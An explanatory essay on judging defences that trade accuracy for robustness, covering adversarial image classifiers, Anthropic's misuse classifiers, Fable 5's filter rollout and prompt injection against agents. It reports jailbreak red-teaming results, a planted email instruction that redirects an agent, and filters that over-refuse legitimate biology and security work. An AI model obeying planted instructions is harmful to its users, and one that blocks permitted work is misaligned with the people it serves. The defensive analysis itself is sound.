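Kannan and colleagues tested logit pairing on ImageNet. The attacker knew everything about the model, could change each colour value by up to 16/255, and had to make the model give one particular wrong label. Against attacks of up to ten steps, the ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 0.7%. A network trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images had 3.9%, and logit pairing raised this to 27.9%. Clean accuracy fell to 72%. The researchers called this drop slight and believed the gains outweighed it.

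The requirement that attackers be present at least 7.1% of the time comes from a chart that Gilmer and colleagues reprinted and credited to the same work. The chart compares the three models across attack shares, and mixed training is never the best choice. If the chart was calculated from the robust accuracies above, 7.1% corresponds to a loss of about 2.1 points of accuracy on expected inputs. Mixed training gained only 3.2 points of robust accuracy, so it would have been the best choice at some attack share only if it had lost less than about a quarter of a point on expected inputs.

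Engstrom and colleagues significantly lowered the released ImageNet model's accuracy just by raising the number of attack steps from the default 20 to 100. Their full attack reduced its robust accuracy to 0.6% and produced the wrong label they had chosen 98.6% of the time. In plots of the loss around individual images, the surface was sometimes bumpier than an undefended network's. Following the gradient takes longer on such a surface, which may be why shorter attacks missed errors that longer ones found.

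A robust accuracy of 0.6% is no better than the ordinary network's 0.7%, so there is no break-even share. Even if the ordinary network had scored 0%, the break-even share would have risen from 7.1% to about 78%.

The developers said that their figures came from unreleased models, and they were still investigating those models when Engstrom and colleagues published. Caution is also warranted because the model in that test was trained on clean examples, whereas the developers mainly recommended combining logit pairing with mixed training, as Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*.

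Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained the combinations themselves on Tiny ImageNet and searched for the attack settings that did the most damage. Their strongest attack took 400 steps from each of 100 random starting points. The break-even shares in the table follow from their accuracy figures if all errors are equally harmful and the ordinary network is the baseline.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, strongest attack | Break-even share, ten-step attack | Break-even share, strongest attack |
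|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 0.4% | – | – |
| Half the images attacked | 46.3% | 9.4% | 24% | 43% |
| Half attacked, with logit pairing | 45.2% | 13.5% | 26% | 37% |
| All images attacked | 41.2% | 16.3% | 35% | 43% |
| All attacked, with logit pairing | 37.0% | 16.5% | 43% | 50% |

Logit pairing seemed to help, but much less than its developers had reported. Adding it to mixed training raised robust accuracy by 4.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Adding it to full adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is two images in a sample of 1,000. The robust accuracy of a model that the developers had released for this dataset fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gain came from real robustness or from a loss surface that was still hard for their attack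 to search.

Logit squeezing, a related method that penalises large scores and needs less compute, shows how much testing with a weak attack can distort the decision. On CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and reached 27.0% robust accuracy against the default attack, which gives a break-even share of 4.6%. The strongest attack cut robust accuracy to 1.7%, which raises the break-even share to 43%.

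The chart was a sensible way to justify a defence, but one of its numbers was wrong, and no estimate of the attack share could have corrected it. Kannan and colleagues had warned that their defences were not yet sufficient to secure a real system and that someone might develop attacks against them.

### What the formula leaves out

Companies rarely know what share of their inputs are attacks. They can sometimes rule out a high share by having people review a random sample. If the true share were 7.3%, a sample of 40 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no attack, so 40 clean inputs are fair evidence that the share is lower. Ruling out a share of 0.08% in the same way takes about 3,800 clean inputs. This works only for attacks that a reviewer can recognise, and a reviewer may not recognise a change of 8/255 per colour value.

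The attack share can also change because of the decision itself, since attackers respond to the defence. Suppose attackers send 10% of the inputs to an undefended classifier with 99.5% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. It makes about 10.5 errors per 100 inputs. The company switches to the model with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, most attackers give up, and their share falls to 1%. Errors fall to about 6.6 per 100. An evaluator who now uses 1% for both models will conclude that the defence isn't worth having, because the undefended model would make only about 1.5 errors per 100 at that share. But if the company removes the defence and the attackers return, errors rise to about 10.5 per 100 again. The comparison therefore needs a separate estimate of the attack share for each model.

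A defence may also push attackers towards inputs it does not cover. If the other attackers learn to crop their pictures, the row for a quarter of attacks in the table above could describe the same company a year later.

Robust accuracy is an average over single inputs, so it does not account for an attacker who can retry. If an attacker needs one success and may try several photographs, each with an independent 24.72% chance of fooling the defended model, the chance of success grows with each additional photograph. The undefended model always fails, so retries reduce the defended model's advantage over it.

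| Photographs the attacker may try | Attacker's success against the defended model | Robustness gain per attacker | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75 points | One attacker per 13 ordinary inputs |
| 5 | 76% | 24 points | One attacker per 4 ordinary inputs |
| 10 | 94% | 6 points | One attacker per ordinary input |

A defence that seemed to stop three quarters of attacks stops about one attacker in 17 when each attacker gets ten tries. If the harm comes from the first success, as with a locked door, the evaluator should measure the share of attackers who get through at least once. If every success does its own harm, as with spam, the average over inputs is the right measure.

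### Comparing models without one attack share

An evaluator who can't estimate the attack share can plot each model's expected cost for every share from 0% to 100%. Each plot is a straight line, and the model with the lowest line at a given share is the best choice for that share. For the Tiny ImageNet models of Mosbach and colleagues, at equal error costs, ordinary training is best up to a share of 37%, mixed training with logit pairing from there to 59%, and full adversarial training up to about 95%. Mixed training alone is never best, as in the original chart. A company choosing among these models at equal error costs can pick ordinary training without a more precise estimate if it is sure that attackers send less than a third of its inputs. The plot depends on the cost assumed for each kind of error, so it's sensible to draw it for more than one set of costs.

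Planning for the worst case means choosing the model with the highest robust accuracy, as if every input were an attack. Goodfellow considered this too pessimistic for most systems. A milder version assumes the highest share of attacks that seems plausible. If that is 10%, the defended CIFAR-10 model makes about 8.2 errors per 100 inputs and the undefended one 10.5, so a worst-case planner would choose the defended model. That choice prevents 2.2 errors per 100 inputs if the share is actually 10%, but adds 5.9 if there are no attacks. This caution is easier to justify when an adversarial error could be a disaster, but in that case giving adversarial errors a high weight leads to the same choice and also records the reason for it.

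Some researchers average over attack strengths instead. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, proposed a measure called expected robustness:

$$\text{expected robustness} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \text{Acc}_\varepsilon(f)\; d\varepsilon$$

Acc_ε is the model's accuracy when the attacker's budget is ε, and ε_g is the largest budget the evaluator cares about. To estimate the average accuracy over budgets up to ε_g, the evaluator attacks the model at several budgets, plots the accuracies and measures the area under the curve.

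The measure can reverse a ranking based only on the largest budget. Ngnawé and colleagues tried two ways of training a network to recognise dog breeds, one with full-strength attacks from the start and the other with attacks that grew stronger during training.

| Training attacks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength throughout | 68.9% | 31.6% | 50.6% |
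| Gradually stronger | 78.4% | 26.3% | 53.2% |

The second model is less robust at the largest budget but has higher expected robustness. By the break-even formula, the second model is usually better too. When costs are equal, the first model is better only if full-strength attacks make up more than 64% of inputs.

With even weighting over all budgets, the measure gives unaltered inputs zero weight and treats nearly every input as attacked, at half strength on average. Ngnawé and colleagues nonetheless describe it as closer to reality, because inputs may or may not have been altered. It is also unclear why an attacker who can use the full budget would use less, unless larger changes are harder to make or easier to notice. The researchers allow other weights, so for a system with a 1% attack share, the evaluator could put 99% of the weight on unaltered inputs and spread the rest over the strengths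 that real attackers use. This is the same as the break-even calculation, with *G* averaged over strengths.

An average over budgets can also rise because of gains at accuracies too low to be useful. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a machine that reads handwritten addresses. If more than 5% of its readings are wrong, the mistakes cost more than the labour it saves, so it isn't worth using whether the error rate is 20% or 40%. The paper's measure counts accuracy as zero at any budget where it falls below a minimum. With the minimum at 70% on CIFAR-10, a model trained against small changes scored higher than models trained against larger changes. The gains from training against larger changes were mostly at accuracies below 70%.

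The result depends heavily on the minimum clean accuracy, since a small difference in accuracy can decide whether a model gets full credit or none. Still, a company that has such a minimum should apply it before any other calculation. If customers will leave when clean accuracy drops below 95%, the company should reject a model with 93.6%, whatever share of inputs is adversarial.

### Protecting the system around the model

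A company can also leave the classifier alone and make its mistakes less harmful. The voice assistant that announces each command and the car that stays safe when its sign classifier is wrong both work this way. Gilmer and colleagues gave other examples:

- Apple's Face ID checks a depth map and a heat map of the face as well as the picture. This makes some attacks harder, although people have still fooled it.
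- A social media site can ban an account the first time it uploads a prohibited picture, and let users flag what the classifier missed.
- A guard at a checkpoint can compare the visitor with the photograph that the face recognition system has matched.

Measures like these reduce the harm from an adversarial error whichever classifier the company uses, so they weaken the case for a less accurate one. If user reports and human review undo 90% of the harm from successful attacks, the break-even share for the 5.9-point loss rises from 7.3% to 44%. Some of the measures, such as the car's controls, also help with ordinary errors.

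Alerts annoy people, reviewers must be paid, and a ban can hit an innocent user whose picture the classifier misread. The evaluator should count these drawbacks in the same units as classification errors. Gilmer and colleagues did not dismiss better classifiers, which can still serve as a second layer of defence, but they wanted people to consider the rest of the system when judging a threat.

### What a written justification must contain

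Anyone who has to approve the decision, or revisit it in a year, should be able to repeat the calculation from the record. Besides the two duties and the weight given to each kind of error, Gilmer and colleagues wanted defence papers to state whether the defence is meant to withstand other attacks, such as the test-set attack. A full record would have these parts:

1. The system, the proposed defence, and the model the company would use without it.
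2. The expected inputs, with a range for the attack share and the evidence for it.
3. The attack class, and an estimate of how many real attacks fall inside it.
4. Clean and robust accuracy for both models on the same inputs, with the attacks used and the margins of error.
5. The cost of each kind of error, and who estimated it.
6. The break-even attack share, recalculated with the least favourable plausible figures.
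7. What the company tried in order to avoid the loss, and which protections outside the model it considered.
8. The decision, the person responsible, and the findings that would reopen it.

Here is a short example. The company is invented, and its accuracy figures are those of the two WideResNet-28-10 models on RobustBench.

A marketplace uses a classifier to find photographs of banned goods and is considering replacing it with an adversarially trained network of the same design. The new network defends against changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. It would lower clean accuracy from 94.8% to 93.7% and raise robust accuracy from 0% to 63.9%, measured under AutoAttack and an adaptive attack. Moderators found nine evasion attempts in 10,000 random uploads, so the attack share is about 0.09%, and probably between 0.04% and 0.17%. Of 60 evasion attempts caught last year, three used small pixel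 changes of this kind (5%, and probably no more than 14%), and the rest used cropping, stickers or misleading backgrounds. The support team puts an ordinary error at €0.20 and a banned item that gets through at €10. The new network would therefore add 1.1 errors per 100 ordinary uploads, costing €0.22, and stop about 3.2 of every 100 attacks, saving €32. It would break even if attacks made up 0.7% of uploads, or 0.25% if 14% of attacks used small pixel changes, and both figures are above the highest plausible attack share. No published model of this size does better on both accuracy measures, but a button for reporting listings would work against every kind of evasion. The marketplace will therefore keep the present classifier and add the button. The head of trust and safety will reopen the decision if more than a fifth of evasion attempts use small pixel changes. The main doubt is that moderators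 may have overlooked such changes, so the team will run both networks on the 10,000 uploads and inspect every photograph on which they disagree.

If all the evasion attempts had been small pixel changes, the break-even share would have been about 0.03%, and the company should have adopted the defence. The decision depends far more on the type of attack than on the 1.1 points of accuracy.

### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask

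Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. The text on the European Commission's page sets no numerical level for any of the three and no rule for trading one against another. Providers must state accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use, so if a defence lowers clean accuracy, the stated figure will be lower. The article does not explicitly require them to state robust accuracy.

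The article requires measures against adversarial inputs "where appropriate", and security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. This seems to allow a provider to reject a defence that reduces accuracy too much, provided it can explain why. The article also allows providers to achieve robustness through backup and fail-safe plans, so protection outside the model can count.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, which the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls its most consequential change. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and sets these dates:

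| High-risk systems | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market on the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Union gave delays in technical standards as one reason for simplifying the Act. Article 15 leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage, so for now providers have to choose their own methods and justify them.

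In the United States, NIST's guidance, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is voluntary. It defines risk by how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be, which roughly matches the attack share and the cost of an error in the break-even formula. It doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. Vassilev said in a slide presentation that nobody can maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time, so organisations have to accept trade-offs and set priorities for each use.

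## Example: filters that stop misuse of language models

Companies train language models such as Anthropic's Claude to decline requests for help with weapons. Some users still get answers with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past that training. To stop them, a company can add a filter, a separate model that reads each conversation and blocks the ones that look dangerous.

An evaluator can judge such a filter the same way as a defence for an image classifier. The ordinary inputs are users' harmless requests, and the attack class is attempts to extract dangerous weapons information. The undefended baseline is the same language model without the filter. The losses are refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal), delay and extra computation.

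### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic trained from written rules. These rules, called a "constitution", list permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes example requests and replies for each item on both lists, and the developers use these examples to train two classifiers. One checks the user's input, while the other checks the reply as the model writes it and keeps estimating how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

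The permitted list affects security as well as convenience. Adding its examples to the training data improved robustness by over 40%. The developers set the thresholds to keep over-refusal below a fixed limit. A classifier that confuses homework with weapons research needs a more lenient threshold to stay under that limit, which lets more attacks through.

Sharma and colleagues had in mind an attacker who lacks expertise and needs reliable, detailed help with most steps of a long process. They therefore designed the filter mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field, rather than to stop every harmful answer.

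A filter can be valuable even if it gives only partial protection. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps, and an unfiltered model gives a novice a 95% chance of completing each one. The novice then has about a 7.7% chance of completing them all. If the filter removes enough detail from 40% of the answers to cut the chance on those steps to 50%, the average chance per step falls to 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 falls to about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues presented this calculation only as an illustration. A real novice could recover from some mistakes by asking again, so the true reduction would be smaller.

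### The systems behind the first results

The best-known results in the paper come from two systems. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

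The second system used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai and required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test of its robustness, 86% of the generated attacks succeeded against the unfiltered model and 4.4% against the filtered one, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about the paper.

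The 3,000 hours measure the robustness of one system and the 0.38 points measure the accuracy lost by another, so together they don't describe the trade-off in either system. An intermediate version used the newer methods but kept the prototype's coverage of a wider range of weapons, and it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. That is probably a fairer estimate of how many wrong refusals the wider protection would have caused at the time.

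In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of the filter designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got past it on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that attacking the demonstration was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough and nobody updated the filter during the week.

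Even so, the second system's loss is easy to justify on average. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, then by the break-even formula the filter is worth using if a successful attack does at least about 470 times as much harm as refusing a harmless request. Most people would put the harm from a chemical weapon higher than that.

### Nineteen conversations

An increase of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations is 19 more conversations. Anthropic wrote that this increase was not statistically significant, but that depends on the method of comparison.

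The paper computes error bars for each refusal rate separately. Suppose the unfiltered model refused 50 of the 5,000 conversations and the filtered one refused 69. If these were two independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.05 to 0.81 percentage points, which includes zero, so the increase could be due to chance.

But adding a filter to a fixed set of replies can only add refusals. If both systems were tested on the same conversations with the same replies, the filter blocked all 19, and no conversation went from refused to answered. The formula for paired samples then gives an interval of about 0.21 to 0.55 points, which is clearly above zero. Sharma and colleagues used the same replies for both systems in a separate test on chemistry questions. If they generated new replies for each system in the main test, some of the 19 could instead come from random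 variation in what the model itself refuses.

The increase is therefore probably real, and between two and six conversations per thousand. At the measured rate, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them.

### Computing and delay

Sharma and colleagues used 1,000 real exchanges to estimate how much computation the classifiers added. The inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens (words or parts of words), and the replies about 600. Both classifiers were versions of the same small model, so about 97% of the added computation came from processing the inputs.

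The second classifier checks the reply as the model writes it so that users can see text straight away, but the system can't take back what it has already shown. In a test with 10,000 attacks, the filter blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases it stopped the reply only after harmful information had appeared. Holding back each reply until it was complete would prevent this but make every user wait.

### A cheap check before a costly one

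A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor that checks most traffic with almost no extra computation. While a language model writes, it produces many internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. The probe adds very little work because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

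If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the request and the reply together. This classifier is a small language model trained for the task. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%, and refuses if the result is too high.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a filter records its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. More than 99% of the exchanges that the probe passed on were therefore not flagged, and the only loss on those was some extra computing.

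The saving is easy to reproduce. In an earlier two-stage version, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second classifier and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the second classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, that version uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. With a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the total is about 0.055 units, or an eighth as much.

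The paper compares four systems. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
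| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The difference in compute is large, but the differences in robustness are less certain because the counts of vulnerabilities are so small. If the final system were as easy to attack as the last generation, attackers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attackers also faced different questions and rewards in different rounds, and the filters protected different Claude models. The evidence that the final system is more robust than the two before it is even weaker.

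### Why the refusal rates disagree

The final system refuses 12 to 14 more requests per 100,000 in live traffic than two of the others. Cunningham and colleagues called the rate acceptable but did not explain the increase. The probe is one likely cause. In their tests, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and it carries more than half of the weight in the final score. The difference may also arise because the figures come from different models and periods. If the probe is responsible, the company accepted 14 more refusals per 100,000 requests than with the two-stage system in return for cutting the filter's computation by seven eighths.

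The older generation appears in the same paper with two refusal rates, 0.38% and 0.073%. Chance can't explain the gap, because a true rate of 0.073% would give about four refusals in 5,000 conversations, far fewer than 19. The paper doesn't reconcile the two, but its descriptions show that they belong to different set-ups:

| | 0.38% | 0.073% |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Increase over the unfiltered model | Share of traffic the filter refused |
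| Counted on | 5,000 sampled conversations | Live requests |
| Forbidden content | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Strictness | Up to 0.5 points more refusals allowed on multi-turn WildChat conversations | Set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat |

The last row is probably the main reason. The developers tuned the second set-up to refuse far less of WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Counting conversations also gives a higher rate than counting requests, because a long conversation has several chances to trigger the filter.

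The choice between these baselines changes how large the improvement looks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The drop is 32% when measured from the older design's 0.073% in the same comparison.

### Most flags are false

A filter that refuses only 0.05% of traffic can still be wrong about most of the requests it refuses. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack. The filter refuses 50 of those 100,000 requests, so even if it catches the attack, the other 49 refusals (98%) are mistakes. For half of the refusals to be correct, at least one request in 4,000 would have to be an attack.

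Anthropic's page gives the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", whereas in the paper it is the rate on all queries. The two rates are almost the same because so few queries are attacks.

A company shouldn't ban a user because of one flag, since that user is nearly always innocent. Repeated flags are better evidence, and Anthropic has suggested investigating users who get them. But harmless flags are not spread evenly across users, so a chemist who asks about toxic compounds every day may get more flags than a careful attacker.

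### Over-refusal on benchmarks and live traffic

Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons filter on several kinds of harmless chemistry question as well as on general traffic.

| Test inputs | Share the filter blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations on any subject | 0.38% |
| MMLU, chemistry exam questions | 1.5% |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| GPQA, very advanced chemistry questions | 26% |

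In the WildChat test, the model itself had already refused 3.6% of the conversations, so about 7% of these chemistry users in total would have received no answer. A user asking GPQA-like questions would lose about one answer in four, although the average loss across all users is below half a percent. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the loss was avoidable.

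Other benchmarks collect harmless requests that look harmful. Sharma and colleagues used one of these, OR-Bench, to help set their thresholds, and allowed the filter to raise the refusal rate on it by up to 5 percentage points, ten times the limit for multi-turn WildChat conversations. Such benchmarks are useful for comparing filters and finding which harmless requests they block. Evaluators can't use them to predict how many users a filter will affect, because the benchmarks consist of the requests most likely to cause false alarms. To predict that, evaluators would have to know how common each kind of request is in the company's own traffic.

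WildChat is closer to ordinary use, but it isn't a reliable substitute for live traffic either. Cunningham and colleagues set the first two filters in their comparison to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On live traffic, one refused 0.073%, nearly twice the other's 0.038%, although part of that difference may come from the models they protected.

### Security and biology researchers and Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use at that point, with much broader filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists three areas the filters cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a filter detects a request in one of these areas, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer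 than 5% of sessions.

The rate for any one profession can differ greatly from that average. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 sessions are about biology and all of them fall back, while 1% of the rest do. The overall rate is then about 3%, which fits the company's figure, yet biologists never get an answer from the new model.

The complaints suggest that something like this happened. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reported that in early July Fable 5 would not do anything even remotely related to biology, including interpreting data from a standard method for studying molecules. Security specialists had similar trouble. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran quoted in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, said asking for secure code counted as cybersecurity work and led to a downgrade. Suiche thought the filter reacted to keywords.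 Anthropic describes it as a set of trained AI systems, but a trained classifier can also rely too heavily on particular words.

The security filter became stricter within weeks. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to the model after Amazon researchers reported a way past the filter, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an added classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that this classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argues that the filters flagged defensive work and sent it to weaker models, leaving defenders slower than attackers.

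Some experts also doubted the benefit. CyberScoop reported that dozens signed an open letter against the government's restriction. They wrote that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good" compared with other leading models. If so, an attacker whom the filter stops can use another model, and the filter prevents less harm than its block rate implies. Defenders can also switch models, but they lose time doing so.

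A separate dispute concerned a filter, at first invisible to users, on requests to help develop advanced language models. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make this filter visible, said "We made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers. Visibility matters for measurement as well as fairness, because people who don't know that a filter has changed their answer can't report the mistake. Complaints will therefore understate the loss from a hidden filter.

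### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, and expected this to frustrate legitimate users. The company gave several reasons for this decision.

The first was the size of the possible harm. Anthropic's tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, including with help they could not find elsewhere. In one test, its newest models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy uses such viruses, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and was no longer sure this was enough.

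Harmful and beneficial requests can also be hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A well-resourced attacker can present dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic therefore set the filters to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. This "safety margin" means someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only low-risk material.

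Another reason was that a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everybody, including the many users who never ask about biology. Anthropic also considered an answer from Opus 4.8 far better than a refusal.

As evidence of the filters' benefit, Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. The company agreed that weaker models could find the software flaws described in Amazon's report, but maintained that the underlying model, without the filters, was better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws.

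Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the filtered release of Fable 5 with. Biologists lost every improvement the new model offered if the comparison is with an unfiltered release. If it is with a later release, they lost almost nothing, because they could still use Opus 4.8, and everyone else gained. Anthropic's argument is strong if waiting was the only safe alternative, but weaker if a narrower filter could have been ready sooner, which outsiders cannot check.

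### Narrower filters

In August 2026, Anthropic reduced the loss by rewriting the biology filter's rules and retraining the filter. It reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. The change mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biology researchers, who had lost the most, still could not use Fable 5 for their research.

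The company wrote that the new filter still generally catches harmful and professional research requests, but the announcement gives no before-and-after figures for robustness. Without them, an evaluator can't tell how much of the original loss of accuracy was avoidable and how much the company removed by accepting more risk.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding tool will see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the security filter. The page also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the reduction comes from letting the model look for software flaws, which the old filter blocked on purpose. That change narrows the attack class rather than making the filter more accurate. The filter still diverts requests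 to write code that exploits a flaw, or to test a system's defences by attacking it.

### Vetted access for professionals

A company can also give checked professionals a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different filters. It has two programmes:

- The **Cyber Verification Program** is for defensive security work. In September 2026 it offered some less capable models with reduced security filters, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos models soon.
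- The **Life Sciences Verification Program** gives researchers Mythos 5.1 with filters designed for professional research, while the filters for other fields stay in place. Anthropic set it up with the US government and had enrolled the first participants.

Vetting splits the expected inputs into groups with different attack shares. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks every biology request. By the break-even formula, the filter is worth having if a successful attack does at least 10,000 times as much harm as a lost answer. If vetting lowers the attack share to one in a million, the attack must do at least a million times as much harm as a lost answer. Vetted researchers also tend to lose more from each blocked request, so the harm from an attack would have to be even greater to justify the filter. A strict filter for the public and a lenient one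 for vetted professionals can therefore both be right. These attack shares are invented, and a real evaluator would need evidence that vetting lowers the share that much.

For possible mass-casualty weapons, even a ratio of a million may not justify removing every filter. A vetted account can be stolen, and an approved organisation can employ someone with bad intentions. Keeping the filters for other fields limits what the thief or employee could do.

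Vetting also helps only the people who pass it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only some US organisations had access, though the company was working with the government to extend it to others, including some abroad. Students, independent researchers and small firms may have legitimate questions but no institution to vouch for them. Once large laboratories have vetted access, fewer influential users will complain about the public filter, so the company should keep measuring over-refusal separately for the users who still have to go through it.

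## Example: protecting AI agents from planted instructions

A misuse filter guards against hostile users, but attackers can also reach an AI system whose user is honest. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email, a web browser or a bank account, to carry out tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. The model receives the request and the emails as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from information, so it may follow the planted instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

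The ordinary inputs are honest requests that involve harmless documents and web pages. The attack class is instructions planted in whatever the agent reads. The loss in accuracy is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent would complete without protection but fails to complete with it.

### Three measures of an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for this problem. It simulates an office workspace, a messaging service, a travel agency and an online bank, and contains 97 user tasks across these environments, such as paying a bill stored in a file. It pairs each task with every attacker goal for the same environment, such as sending money to the attacker's account, which gives 629 attack cases. A program then inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

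| AgentDojo's measure | What it counts | Counterpart for an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | Tasks completed without an attack | Clean accuracy |
| Utility under attack | Attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker | Robust accuracy |
| Targeted attack success rate | Attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal | Share of attacked images that get the wrong label the attacker chose |

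The last two measures need not add up to 100%, because an agent can complete neither the user's task nor the attacker's. In one protected agent's test, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed the user's task in only 195 of those cases.

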